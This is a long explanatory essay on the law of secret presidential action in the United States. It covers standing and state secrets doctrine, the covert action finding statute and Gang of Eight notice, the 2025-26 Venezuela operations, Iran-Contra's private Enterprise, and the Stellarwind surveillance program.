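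The Act neither authorizes nor forbids the order. In 1971, when cloud seeding was the usual kind of weather modification, Congress decided who had to file reports, not what a president may do to the atmosphere. A president who argued that the exemption shows Congress accepted secret federal projects would be reading too much into it.

Congress could amend the Act to make federal agencies publish a report before releasing any particles. The secret order would then violate a statute. The president might still have an argument for the flights, but to hide them he would have to claim that Congress has no power to require the report. One order can therefore fall into two of Jackson's categories, with the flights in the zone of twilight and the secrecy against the will of Congress.

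### Why courts seldom rule on secret acts

Frankfurter observed in the steel case that the framers did not make judges "the overseer of our government". A federal court can decide only a real dispute, and the person suing must have standing, which requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The steel companies had standing. A farmer whose crops fail may never suspect the Air Force, and even if she does, she will struggle to prove that the particles caused that year's drought.

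Taxpayers usually can't sue merely because they want to know what the government is doing. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), William Richardson challenged the law that let the CIA keep its spending secret. He relied on the Constitution's requirement that the government publish regular accounts of public money. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that he lacked standing because all taxpayers shared his complaint. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that perhaps nobody could bring such a case, and took this as a reason to leave the matter to Congress and "ultimately to the political process". That answer is reasonable for policies the public knows about, but Richardson was asking for information that voters would need to use that process.

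*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made it harder to sue over secret surveillance. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that expanded the government's power to intercept foreigners' communications. They often spoke to people abroad whom the government might want to monitor, and some had paid to travel to meet them in person. The Court held, again by five to four, that they lacked standing because they could not show that surveillance of their own conversations was "certainly impending". It also held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid the surveillance they feared.

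The plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was monitoring them because that information was secret. The government had assured the Court that other people could challenge the law, since prosecutors had to notify defendants when they used evidence from this surveillance. Prosecutors had not been giving these notices and began only later that year.

Someone with an obvious injury may still lose a lawsuit because of the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Reynolds*, a case about a crashed Air Force plane. The head of a department must personally consider the material and formally claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that revealing the material would harm national security. If so, nobody may use it as evidence, however badly the other side needs it. The case can sometimes go on without it, but a judge may dismiss the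 lawsuit if any trial would risk exposing the secret.

Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said the CIA had mistaken him for a terrorist and held him in a secret prison in Afghanistan. Newspapers had widely reported his story, but a federal appeals court dismissed his lawsuit in 2007 because proving or defending against his claims would have required evidence about how the CIA ran such operations. A leak can therefore inform the public about a secret program without giving its victims a way to challenge it in court.

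Judges seldom see secret orders, so it is usually government lawyers who apply Jackson's categories to them. These lawyers may be honest and careful, but their client wants to go ahead, and nobody is there to argue the other side. The steel companies' lawyers found that Congress had rejected seizures in 1947 and used this against Truman. When an order is secret, the government's own lawyers have to look for that kind of evidence against it.

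### Lawful but not legitimate

Suppose Congress passed a law allowing the president to "take any measures necessary to cool the planet, and to keep them secret". The order to the Air Force would then have the strongest legal position in Jackson's scheme. Some judges might object that Congress had delegated too much power, although Thomas argued in the tariff case that Congress may delegate many of its powers without limit. But citizens could not tell from such a vague law what they had authorized, and they would have no way to object once the flights began.

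Courts use Jackson's categories to divide power between the president and Congress, but the categories don't require either to inform the public. Roberts did address accountability to the public in *Slaughter*, writing that a president must be able to fire subordinates so that they stay accountable to him, and "the President to the people" (quoted in CBS News' *How the Supreme Court ruled on Trump's agenda*, 2026). The power to fire may make officials obey a secret order more reliably, but it doesn't help voters judge an order they don't know about.

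Jackson acknowledged that a president can appeal to his election, in which the whole country has a part, and that no one else in public life can compete with him for the public's attention. He thought this should make courts more careful about expanding presidential power, because a president's prestige and control of his party already weaken the people who are supposed to check him.

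## Presidential findings for covert action

Jackson wanted Congress to write public rules for emergency powers in advance. Congress has done roughly this for covert action, in which the US government tries to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding its role. The effects can be very visible. If the CIA pays truck drivers to strike until a foreign government falls, everyone in that country will notice the strike, but the CIA's payments are meant to stay secret.

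Common Dreams' *The Third Door*, an opinion piece from August 2026, cites Lindsey O'Rourke's count that the United States tried to replace foreign governments 64 times secretly and six times openly from 1947 to 1989. Today a president must sign a written determination, called a finding, before any covert action, but for much of the Cold War presidents deliberately avoided signing anything.

### Plausible denial

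Under the older practice of plausible denial, a president approved an operation in a way that let him later deny knowing about it. Radsan (2009), in *An Overt Turn on Covert Action*, explains that presidents often implied their approval, and that CIA officers took the blame if something went wrong. The agency carried out "routine" operations without asking the president beforehand or telling him afterwards. The CIA clearly believed it had permission to assassinate Fidel Castro, but neither President Kennedy nor his brother seems to have put anything in writing.

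Roosevelt wrote "OK", leaving a record of his approval that historians could find. Under plausible denial, presidents left no such record, so Hamilton's argument that a single president is easy to blame no longer held. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, Kennedy told the CIA's director that a prime minister would have had to resign, but "under our system it is you who must go".

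The public couldn't learn much from the law either. The National Security Act of 1947 let the CIA perform "other functions and duties related to intelligence" as the National Security Council directed. Clark Clifford, who helped draft it, later testified that the drafters didn't mention covert action by name because they thought advertising it would harm the country. Few legislators complained. When the CIA offered Senator John Stennis a briefing on one operation, he replied, "Just go ahead and do it—but I don't want to know!"

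### From Hughes-Ryan to the 1991 statute

Congress became less trusting after Watergate and revelations about CIA operations in Chile. In 1974 it passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on foreign operations, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president found each one important to national security. The president also had to report each operation "in a timely fashion" to the appropriate committees.

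A president who has made a finding can't easily deny knowing about the operation, so the amendment ended plausible denial within the government. But it didn't require the finding to be in writing, and people disagreed about whether a report could be timely if it came after the operation had started. Radsan points out that Congress can't cut off money for an operation that has already happened.

In 1975 the Senate created a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate abuses by the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee seriously considered recommending a total ban on covert action. It decided instead that presidents should still be able to use covert action against grave, unforeseen threats when open methods would not be enough, and that they should tell the oversight committees first. Its work led to the permanent Senate and House intelligence committees (Connecticut Public,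 2025).

Presidents still sometimes told nobody in Congress beforehand. In 1980 Jimmy Carter's administration did not tell the committees about its attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran until the attempt had failed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, most members reportedly understood the need for secrecy. But Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, thought the silence showed distrust. He suggested telling a smaller group in future, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

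Congress adopted this idea in the Intelligence Oversight Act later that year. The act cut the number of committees entitled to notice from eight to two and let the president tell only eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive operations. Senator Howard Baker secured a provision making clear that Congress had no power to approve an operation before it began.

Congress passed the present statute in 1991 in response to the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration concealed arms sales to Iran from the committees for ten months. It defined covert action for the first time and expressly recognized that a president can order it. In Jackson's scheme, a covert action that follows the statute therefore has Congress's authorization, and one that violates it falls in the weakest category.

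### What a finding must contain

Suppose a president wants the CIA to pay the truck drivers. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires her to determine that the payments are necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. The CIA's director can't do this for her. The next section forbids every agency to spend money on a covert action until the president has issued the finding.

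The finding must be in writing. In an emergency, the president can decide before the finding is written, but the decision must be recorded when it is made and turned into a written finding within 48 hours.

Apart from this short allowance, a finding can't authorize anything that has already happened. If a CIA officer starts paying the drivers in May and the president signs in June, the May payments remain unauthorized. This rule prevents a president from secretly ratifying what her subordinates did without her. Congress could have rejected Lincoln's military orders in 1861, but a president who secretly approves past actions is protecting her own administration, and nobody outside it can reject her approval.

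The finding must name every agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. It must also specify whether the president expects to use a third party outside the government, such as a foreign bank that passes the money to the drivers' union, but it doesn't have to identify that party. A company working for the CIA under contract apparently doesn't count as a third party, so the finding might not mention it. The committees can still request information about a covert action, including its legal basis, and agencies must provide it, although the law makes some allowance for protecting sensitive sources and methods.

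A finding can't authorize a violation of the Constitution or of any federal statute. If Congress has banned aid to the drivers' union, the president can't make that aid legal by signing a finding. The clause that sets this limit doesn't mention treaties or foreign law, and the drivers' own country may well have laws against taking a foreign government's money to bring down its government.

Finally, the law prohibits covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The CIA may plant a story about the strike in a foreign newspaper, but not to persuade American readers. The publicity campaigns that hid the CIA's funding of Radio Free Europe might have violated this rule, because they misled Americans about who was paying. But the rule covers only intended influence, so it probably doesn't prohibit planting a foreign story that American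 newspapers repeat without the CIA wanting them to.

### Whom the president must tell

Normally, the president must report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins. She must also report significant changes to the action. If she first approves payments to truck drivers and later wants to give them rifles, she has to notify the committees again.

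If the president determines that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential, she can limit the report on a finding to the Gang of Eight. These are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. She must give written reasons for leaving the others out. She must also tell the other committee members that the finding exists and describe it in general terms, so within the committees it is supposed to be a shallow secret, one known to exist, even when it is a deep secret to everyone else.

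After 180 days, the president must either show the finding to all members of the committees or give the Gang of Eight a new statement of reasons for withholding it. The president can keep submitting new statements every six months indefinitely.

The members of Congress who negotiated the 1991 law expected presidents to use limited notice rarely, and only when an operation was so sensitive, or so dangerous to the people involved, that as few people as possible should know. They expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge among its own officials just as strictly. This gives legislators a sensible way to test a president's reasons for limiting notice. If hundreds of officials already know about an operation, it is hard to argue that telling a committee would create an unacceptable risk.

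The president can also act first and tell Congress later. She must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why she didn't give prior notice. An earlier bill would have set a limit of 48 hours, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it. The executive branch claimed that a president could withhold notice for as long as he thought necessary, while Congress's negotiators thought that "timely" meant within a few days. Bush wrote that he expected to meet that standard, but that he would rely on his constitutional powers if he ever needed longer. The two branches never settled the question. Robert Gates, Bush's nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if a delay lasted more than a few days, but that assurance applied only while he held the job.

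Officials can also fail to report an operation. In a report on the 2008 intelligence authorization bill, the House committee disclosed that the agencies had not told Congress about a "significant covert action activity". The agencies called the omission inadvertent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains*.

### What members can do

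A member of Congress who is told about the payments to the truck drivers can't veto them. She can object to the president in private, and this sometimes works. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who served on the House Intelligence Committee, said he had complained to President George W. Bush at least once and got a policy changed.

Congress's main power over covert action is its control of funding, but this power usually works slowly. The first payments generally come from a contingency fund that Congress fills every year, and the CIA can spend from it without asking Congress. If the goal is to cause a drivers' strike, for example, the drivers may be on strike before any legislator votes on the action. Congressional committees can later refuse to refill the fund, and the CIA may not spend money on an activity for which Congress has denied funding.

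Members have used this power successfully. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action*, by a former House staff director, describes how Congress placed conditions on the CIA's military aid to Angolan rebels under the first President Bush. Two dissenting Democrats on the House committee worked with the chair of the Africa subcommittee on a bill that tied ending both American and Soviet military aid to progress toward free elections. A senior American official later said the measure had helped the negotiations. Congress also cut off money for rebels in Nicaragua in 1984, but newspapers had already reported on that operation.

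Supporters can point out that these overseers are elected, come from both parties and control the budget. Radsan adds that members of Congress have a better sense of what Americans will accept once a secret gets out than a president's staff does. He thinks Kennedy might have avoided the Bay of Pigs by consulting other members besides Senator Fulbright. The Gang of Eight is also entitled to hear about an operation before it starts, whereas Speaker Rayburn heard about the atomic bomb more than a year after Roosevelt had approved the full-scale plants.

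Critics reply that the eight leaders are too isolated to oversee much. In a 2006 letter about a surveillance program, Representative Jane Harman complained that members in such briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. A Speaker briefed for twenty minutes on the truck drivers may not know whether their union has links to a militia, and she can't ask an expert on her staff.

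Congress is partly responsible for this isolation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018), no statute restricts how the committee leaders may share what they learn with their own committees. The senators who sponsored the 1980 law expected the eight leaders to decide when to tell the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. The committees don't appear to have written any, and existing practice seems to follow the executive's wishes.

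A well-informed member still can't tell the public much. In February 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Senate committee, published a short letter telling the CIA's director that he had sent a classified one expressing "deep concerns about CIA activities". The Independent's *Senator expresses ‘deep concern’ about CIA activity in cryptic letter* could not establish whether Wyden meant activities at home or abroad. Voters who trust Wyden learned that something might be wrong, but they couldn't judge whether he was right.

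### A public rule that covers almost anything abroad

Section 3093 is an example of second-order publicity. Anyone can read who may approve a covert action and which legislators must hear about it, and Congress has revised these rules in public. In 2009 the House intelligence committee voted to let the committees, not the president, decide when to limit notice. The White House said the president's advisers would recommend a veto. In 2010 Congress settled for a weaker reform, which included the rule on reviewing limited notice after 180 days. Citizens could follow this debate without learning about any operation.

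The rule is much less specific about what presidents may do. It covers both paying a foreign journalist and overthrowing a government, as long as the aim is to influence conditions abroad. A larger or more dangerous operation may require the president to notify Congress again, but it doesn't require wider consent. *The Third Door* contrasts findings, which have no expiry date, with the War Powers Resolution, under which a president must stop using the armed forces in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress agrees to let them continue.

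Findings can be very broad. President Carter's were short and general until Congress complained. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that George W. Bush's order against al Qaeda after the September 11 attacks was a ten-page modification of a finding Reagan had signed in 1986. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, observed that the agency prefers broad findings because then it doesn't have to go back to the president whenever a plan changes. But a president who signs a broad finding may not know what she has approved, and neither will the committees. Radsan argues that a one-sentence finding would defeat the purpose of the law, though he suspects that some cautious legislators now like vague findings, which let them blame the CIA if something goes wrong.

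A lawyer could argue that the secret flights to cool the planet meet the definition, since they would affect economic conditions abroad and hide the American role. But the members of Congress who passed the 1991 law were mostly thinking of propaganda, political payments and arms for rebels. It would be hard to claim that the public debate about those activities authorized a permanent change to the climate. A secret weapons factory in Tennessee would probably not need a finding, because the law covers operations to influence conditions abroad and exempts traditional military activities.

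Section 3093 never requires the government to publish a finding. The public may therefore never get to evaluate what officials did under the rule, and Pozen treats that evaluation as the last stage of second-order publicity.

### The authorization for Venezuela

On 15 October 2025, President Trump said he had authorized the CIA to act in Venezuela when he was asked about a New York Times report from earlier that day (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela*, 2025). He said he did so because Venezuela had emptied its prisons into the United States and because drugs were coming from there. He wouldn't say whether the CIA could act against Nicolás Maduro, the country's president (Michigan Public, *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela*, 2025). Officials had told the Times that the finding allowed lethal operations,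 which the CIA could conduct alone or with the military (TRT World, *Trump authorises CIA covert action in Venezuela*).

Published accounts do not show which members of Congress received this finding, or when. The law entitled at least the Gang of Eight to see it before the action began, unless Trump withheld prior notice.

Trump's admission let other members respond. That week, senators from both parties filed a resolution to remove American forces from unauthorized hostilities within or against Venezuela, according to *Senators prepare war powers vote on Venezuela*, from Senator Kaine's office. Similar measures failed in both chambers late that year, the Latin Times reported. These votes are some evidence that Congress was willing to let Trump use force, but weaker evidence that it approved of the covert action. The War Powers Resolution applies to the armed forces, not to CIA officers,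 and most members had no right to see the finding they would have been approving.

Trump had acknowledged the authorization but not what the CIA did with it. In late December he told reporters about a large explosion at a Venezuelan dock. Asked whether the CIA was responsible, he said, "I don't want to say that." An official told The Intercept (2025) that they had been briefed on the agency's role in the attack. An Associated Press report on Michigan Public (2025) suggested that Trump might have used the CIA because he expected lawmakers to scrutinize a CIA operation less than a military strike.

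On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and captured Maduro. The raid itself probably didn't need a finding, because it was a military operation that the government openly acknowledged. The administration notified key members of Congress only late that morning, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Some members of Congress said that officials had misled them beforehand. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader and one of the Gang of Eight, said he was told in three classified briefings that the administration was not seeking regime change or planning military action (KSL's *Democratic lawmakers say they were misled on Venezuela, demand a plan*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had repeatedly denied any intention to force regime change (statement from Representative Himes's office, 2026).

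Schumer and Himes are political opponents of the president, outsiders can't read the classified briefings, and plans may have changed after some of them. But if their accounts are accurate, the briefings did more harm than silence would have, because a senator who has heard a firm denial has less reason to ask questions than one who has heard nothing.

Himes also complained that the administration had not contacted him about the raid, although it was in regular contact with Tom Cotton, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee. Republicans answered that the law didn't require a briefing, according to MEAWW's *Rep Jim Himes claims Trump ignored Congress in Venezuela operation*. Semafor's *Congress bristles at limited briefings on boat strikes* (2025) reported that the previous October, officials had briefed only Republican senators on the legal case for military strikes on boats they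 accused of carrying drugs. Both cases show why the Gang of Eight includes the minority party's leaders. If a president can choose to inform only his own party, Congress loses the rivalry that makes its members useful overseers. The cases don't prove that Trump broke the rules on findings, though, because neither the raid nor the boat strikes were covert actions.

Another CIA program became public only because reporters pursued it. Talking Points Memo's *CIA Behind Mystery Strikes on Ecuadorian Fishing Boats* reports that in August 2026 the Washington Post cited a source who said that mysterious attacks on Ecuadorian fishing boats near the Galápagos Islands were part of a covert action program. One boat was still missing, and its crew had presumably died. Even if Trump signed a proper finding and reported it to both committees on time, the law would not have required anyone to tell the fishermen's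 families who had attacked the boat.

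## Iran-Contra and private operators under a secret finding

Before Congress wrote the 1991 rules on findings, two private businessmen, Richard Secord and Albert Hakim, ran two secret operations for President Reagan's White House staff. They helped sell American missiles to Iran under a finding Reagan had signed. They also supplied the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government of Nicaragua, when Congress had cut off American military aid to them. No finding covered the Contra operation, although the two men used the same bank accounts and took instructions from the same officials for both.

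In December 1986 a panel of judges appointed Lawrence Walsh as independent counsel to investigate Iran-Contra. His final report, which opens with the Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary*, is very detailed about who approved what, but parts of it outline a prosecution case that never went to trial.

### The Boland Amendments

The Boland Amendments were a series of spending limits sponsored by Representative Edward Boland. The first, in late 1982, barred the CIA from spending money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. A year later Congress capped aid to the Contras at $24 million. The revelation in April 1984 that the CIA had secretly mined Nicaraguan harbors led Congress to refuse more aid.

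That October Congress cut off military aid. For the next fiscal year, neither the CIA, the Defense Department nor "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" could spend money to support the Contras' military operations, directly or indirectly. In December 1985 Congress passed a version that allowed communications equipment and some advice, but not weapons. It lasted until October 1986. None of the amendments carried criminal penalties.

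Reagan told his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to keep the Contras alive "body and soul". McFarlane gave the job to Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, who worked for the National Security Council, the White House body that advises the president on foreign and military policy. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Iran/contra*, Secretary of State George Shultz warned at a June 1984 meeting that asking other countries for money might look like an "impeachable offense". McFarlane didn't tell the meeting that he had already secured a Saudi promise of $1 million a month. North then recruited Secord, a retired Air Force general, to help the Contras buy arms. In June 1985, North told the Contra leaders that Secord would now choose, buy and deliver their weapons.

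The congressional committees that investigated the affair split over whether the amendment covered the National Security Council. The majority thought it did, and the minority thought North's work was legal. The Office of Independent Counsel's *The Operational Conspiracy* sides with the majority. The Defense Department paid North's salary, and one of his helpers, Joseph Fernandez, was the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica. In November 1985 Senator Patrick Leahy asked Representative Lee Hamilton whether the amendment would stop the council from soliciting money, and Hamilton said it would. Their exchange is good evidence of what those legislators intended, but the record was classified, so a contractor trying to understand the law could not have read it.

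### The Iran findings

The United States had an embargo on selling arms to Iran, but by August 1985 McFarlane had told Israel that Reagan approved of its selling American missiles there, in the hope that Iran would get militants in Lebanon to free American hostages. Whether Reagan gave this first approval is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported from the congressional findings that Reagan told a presidential inquiry that he had approved the early Israeli shipments, then that he had not, and finally that he didn't know.

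In November 1985 Israel had trouble delivering 18 HAWK anti-aircraft missiles, so North brought in Secord and arranged for an aircraft from a company the CIA owned. The CIA had now helped with a covert operation that had no finding. According to the congressional committees' *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), CIA director William Casey sent a draft finding to John Poindexter, who was about to succeed McFarlane.

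Poindexter testified that Reagan signed this finding on 5 December and that it retroactively approved the November shipment. Reagan said he didn't recall signing it. In a hearing transcript from Brown University, Poindexter called the finding "very narrow" and said he had seen one or two other retroactive findings and had always been uncomfortable with them. He kept the December finding in his office and later destroyed it.

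If Poindexter was right, Reagan approved the shipment too late, because the Hughes-Ryan Amendment required a finding before the CIA spent the money. Poindexter's destruction of the document deprived anyone who had worked on the flight of the best evidence that the president had ever approved it.

The finding that governed the later sales came on 17 January 1986. In a memorandum for Reagan, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), North proposed that the CIA, "using an authorized agent as necessary", buy missiles from the Defense Department and sell them to Iran. An earlier attorney general had concluded that, with a finding, the president could let the CIA do this outside the usual reporting rules for arms sales.

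Reagan signed the finding to bring about a more moderate Iranian government, to obtain intelligence, and to free the hostages and prevent further terrorism. He also directed Casey not to report it to Congress until he said otherwise. In the text printed by the Los Angeles Times (1987), the government was to help "third parties and third countries" make contact with Iranian moderates by providing arms. The phrase "third parties" could describe an Iranian broker as easily as Secord, and it doesn't specify how much a private participant could charge or keep.

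Congress learned of the sales only that November, after a Lebanese publication reported them. David Durenberger, the Republican who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the failure to notify Congress bent the spirit of the law but probably not its letter. A former aide to the intelligence committees called it an "unambiguous" violation, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The law's vague requirement of "timely" notice gave Durenberger an argument, though it is hard to describe a ten-month delay as timely.

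### Secord and Hakim's companies

Secord and Hakim, an Iranian-born businessman, called their network of companies the Enterprise. Willard Zucker, an American lawyer in Geneva, managed its shell companies and Swiss bank accounts. On paper Secord and Hakim controlled the Enterprise, but North directed much of the spending. He negotiated the missile prices, approved the purchase of a $250,000 aircraft, and settled an argument between Secord and a subcontractor about who owned the planes.

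The Office of Independent Counsel's *The Enterprise and Its Finances* traces $47.6 million into the network's accounts, including foreign and private donations for the Contras. The largest share came from selling American weapons in 1986. For example, North agreed to a price of $10,000 for each TOW anti-tank missile, for which the government charged about $3,700.

| Sale in 1986 | Paid to the Enterprise | Paid to the US government | Surplus after expenses |
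|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 TOWs for Iran (February) | $10.0 million | $3.7 million | $5.6 million |
| HAWK parts for Iran and replacement TOWs for Israel (May) | $16.7 million | $6.5 million | $9.2 million |
| 500 TOWs for Iran (October) | $3.6 million | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |

The Enterprise therefore had a surplus of about $16 million. Because it mixed money from every source, investigators could not tell exactly how much of this reached the Contras. They could prove $3.6 million, less than a quarter of the surplus, and thought the true figure was at least $1.1 million higher. When Swiss authorities froze the accounts, $7.8 million remained.

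Secord and Hakim each received about $2 million in personal benefits in 1985 and 1986, much of it profit from selling weapons to the Contras. Secord also took more than $1 million in cash, and Hakim more than $550,000, mostly for purposes investigators could not establish. To hide their markups from the Contras, they had Zucker set up a Liberian company with the same name as their Portuguese arms supplier, Defex, so that payments to themselves looked like payments to the supplier.

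The Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Richard V. Secord* describes a $16,000 security system for North's home and a $200,000 investment account for his family, though Walsh could not prove that North accepted any money from the account. Even if North never asked for these gifts, he was receiving them from the people who profited from the instructions he gave the Enterprise.

### Acting inside an approval, beyond it, or without one

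Suppose a city hires a contractor to tear down an abandoned house it owns. If she tears it down, she is acting within the city's approval. If she also sells the copper pipes and keeps the money, she goes beyond that approval. If a clerk tells her to tear down the house next door, she has an official's instructions, but the clerk has no power to give them.

Secord was acting with Reagan's approval when he collected Iran's payment and delivered the missiles in February 1986. Reagan had signed the finding and personally approved both shipments that month. But Secord could claim no better authority than Reagan had. If Reagan broke the law by hiding the sales from Congress, that defect affected Secord's operation even if Secord followed his instructions perfectly.

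Keeping the surplus went beyond the approval. The CIA's general counsel had told North that a finding must list every purpose of an operation, and Reagan's did not include raising money for the Contras. North's memorandum described the seller as an agent of the CIA, and an agent who sells someone else's property normally has to hand over the proceeds.

The main counterargument is that Secord was a dealer, who could keep his markup. Poindexter later claimed to have told Reagan that Secord was a private "middleman", but Poindexter's note from the time indicated that he had briefed Reagan from North's memorandum. The way officials treated the goods also counts against the dealer argument, since Secord could have delivered them himself if he had owned them. In May 1986 McFarlane sent a planeload of HAWK parts back to Israel, although Iran's broker had paid Secord for them and Secord had paid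 the CIA. The parts went to Iran only after Reagan agreed.

Secord was still entitled to some payment for his work. The CIA usually agrees on a contractor's fee in advance, but nobody had done so with Secord. Walsh thought Secord could claim a reasonable fee that an authorized official had agreed to, but not half the proceeds. The exact limit of the approval was therefore unclear, though $16 million was well above it.

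Secord supplied the Contras by relying on officials who lacked the power to approve the operation. North and Poindexter could give him orders, but only a president could make a finding, and Reagan never made one for this work. Reagan's instruction to keep the Contras alive didn't specify an airlift. Even a finding could not have overridden the Boland Amendments. The operation used foreign and private donations, which arguably weren't Congress's money, but it also used American officials, encryption devices and, from February 1986, the proceeds from selling government missiles.

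Unlike the Iran finding, the Boland Amendments were public, so Secord had some warning that North might lack the authority he was using. A pilot might have had much less warning. In April 1986 North took an aircraft that was delivering humanitarian supplies approved by Congress and used it to drop weapons to the Contras. The aircraft's operator was working for both the State Department and the Enterprise at the time.

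The diversion of Iranian money to the Contras involved both kinds of problem. The money came from a sale that Reagan had approved for other purposes, and Poindexter approved its new use.

### What the participants claimed

Poindexter accepted responsibility for the diversion. In testimony printed by the Los Angeles Times (1987), he said, "I made the decision; I felt that I had the authority to do it." He said he had kept it from Reagan to avoid associating him with it, and he was convinced the president would ultimately have thought it a good idea. His secrecy gave Reagan plausible denial, twelve years after Congress had tried to end the practice. Poindexter may have judged Reagan's opinions correctly, but the law required Reagan to make the decision himself.

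North testified that he believed Reagan had authorized the diversion. He and Poindexter could both have been telling the truth, since a subordinate may assume that his boss has asked the president. Walsh found no credible evidence that Reagan had broken a criminal law, and could not prove that Reagan knew about the diversion.

Secord told Congress that he had volunteered for his country and given up his profits, but the Swiss records contradict him. He also denied that there had been a diversion. In his view, he had moved money between his own operations, a defense that holds only if the money was his.

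### How the prosecutions ended

A grand jury indicted Poindexter, North, Secord and Hakim in March 1988. The main charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States, which can mean obstructing the government's lawful work by deceit. Walsh therefore didn't have to prove that they had violated the Boland Amendments, only that they had deceitfully kept Congress and others from doing their jobs.

Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled that the charge described a crime, although Reagan's Justice Department had supported North's request to dismiss it. The administration then refused to release classified information needed for the trial, so Walsh had to drop the charge against North, along with a charge that the diversion was theft. North's jury therefore never decided whether his operations had proper authority.

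Juries convicted North of three lesser crimes, including destroying documents, and Poindexter of five felonies. An appeals court reversed both verdicts because the testimony the two men had given Congress under immunity might have influenced the trials. Secord pleaded guilty to lying to Congress about North's benefits and got two years' probation, according to SourceWatch's *Richard V. Secord*. Fernandez never stood trial, because the next administration also refused to release information. President George H. W. Bush later pardoned several other officials.

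Hakim pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for helping to pay for North's security system. Lake Resources, one of his shell companies, existed mainly to hold a bank account. It pleaded guilty to stealing government property by diverting the arms money, and this was the guilty plea that dealt most directly with exceeding the approval. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Gesell Accepts Hakim Guilty Plea Deal After Calling It ‘Charade’* reports that Gesell complained that the government was getting no chance to recover the money.

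### Why outsiders could not tell the difference

An outsider would have needed the finding, the bank records and a truthful account of North's orders to know which acts had approval. In August 1985 two House committee chairmen asked McFarlane whether his staff was advising the Contras or helping them raise money. He found memoranda by North suggesting that the staff was doing so, withheld them, and assured the House Intelligence Committee that nobody had violated "the letter or spirit" of the law. North denied the activities to committee members in person the following summer.

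In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the Enterprise's planes. The survivor, Eugene Hasenfus, told his captors that he was working for the CIA, but he was working for Secord's supply operation. Administration officials denied any connection with the plane. Congress was about to approve $100 million for the Contras. That vote can't count as ratifying the earlier operation, because officials were still lying to members about it.

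People inside the government were often no better informed. In the summer of 1986 the CIA bought a shipload of weapons without knowing that the seller was the Enterprise, which it learned from a newspaper the following January. On 12 November 1986 a Justice Department lawyer, Charles Cooper, advised that the Iran sales were legal as long as there was a finding. Five days later he learned that Israel had shipped arms before the January 1986 finding, according to a file at the Reagan Library.

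The Iranian buyers got some of the best clues. In June 1986 they obtained an American price list and realized they had paid several times too much for the HAWK parts. By August their broker, Manucher Ghorbanifar, had guessed that the extra money was "going down south", to Central America. But he could not find out whether the president had approved that, and his CIA contacts didn't know either.

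## Stellarwind and the secret legal opinions behind it

FISA, like the Boland Amendments, was a public law. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly approved a surveillance program, code-named Stellarwind, that FISA appeared to forbid without a warrant. A Justice Department lawyer argued in secret opinions that the statute didn't prohibit it, so people who looked up the law were reading rules that the government had secretly set aside.

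### What FISA required and what Stellarwind collected

Congress passed FISA in 1978 to regulate foreign intelligence wiretapping inside the United States. The government generally had to show a judge of the special surveillance court probable cause that its target was a foreign power or an agent of one, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. In an emergency, the attorney general could allow surveillance briefly before going to the court. After a declaration of war, the president could allow it without the court's approval for 15 days. Officials who ignored the statute risked criminal penalties.

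These rules limited the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The NSA needed a court order to intercept a phone call from Ohio to Pakistan on a cable in the United States, but it did not need one to intercept a call from Pakistan to Yemen on the same cable.

In 2009 the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of five agencies described Stellarwind in a classified report that the Justice Department (2015) later released in part. The NSA collected three kinds of information without warrants. It recorded the content of phone calls and internet messages when it had grounds to link one party to terrorism. It also collected telephone metadata, such as the numbers involved and the time and length of each call, and internet metadata, such as the addresses on an email.

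The NSA gathered metadata in bulk. Analysts started from a suspicious number and traced which other numbers had been in contact with it. In 2006 the NSA estimated that analysts would see about one in four million of the phone records. That limits the intrusion somewhat, but the government still held the rest, most of them about people nobody suspected.

Bush's first authorization let the NSA record calls wholly within the United States. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, told the inspectors that he didn't realize this until David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, raised it when they met to discuss renewal. Addington had drafted the document. Hayden said the NSA would not collect such calls, and the next authorization limited the collection of content to communications with one end abroad.

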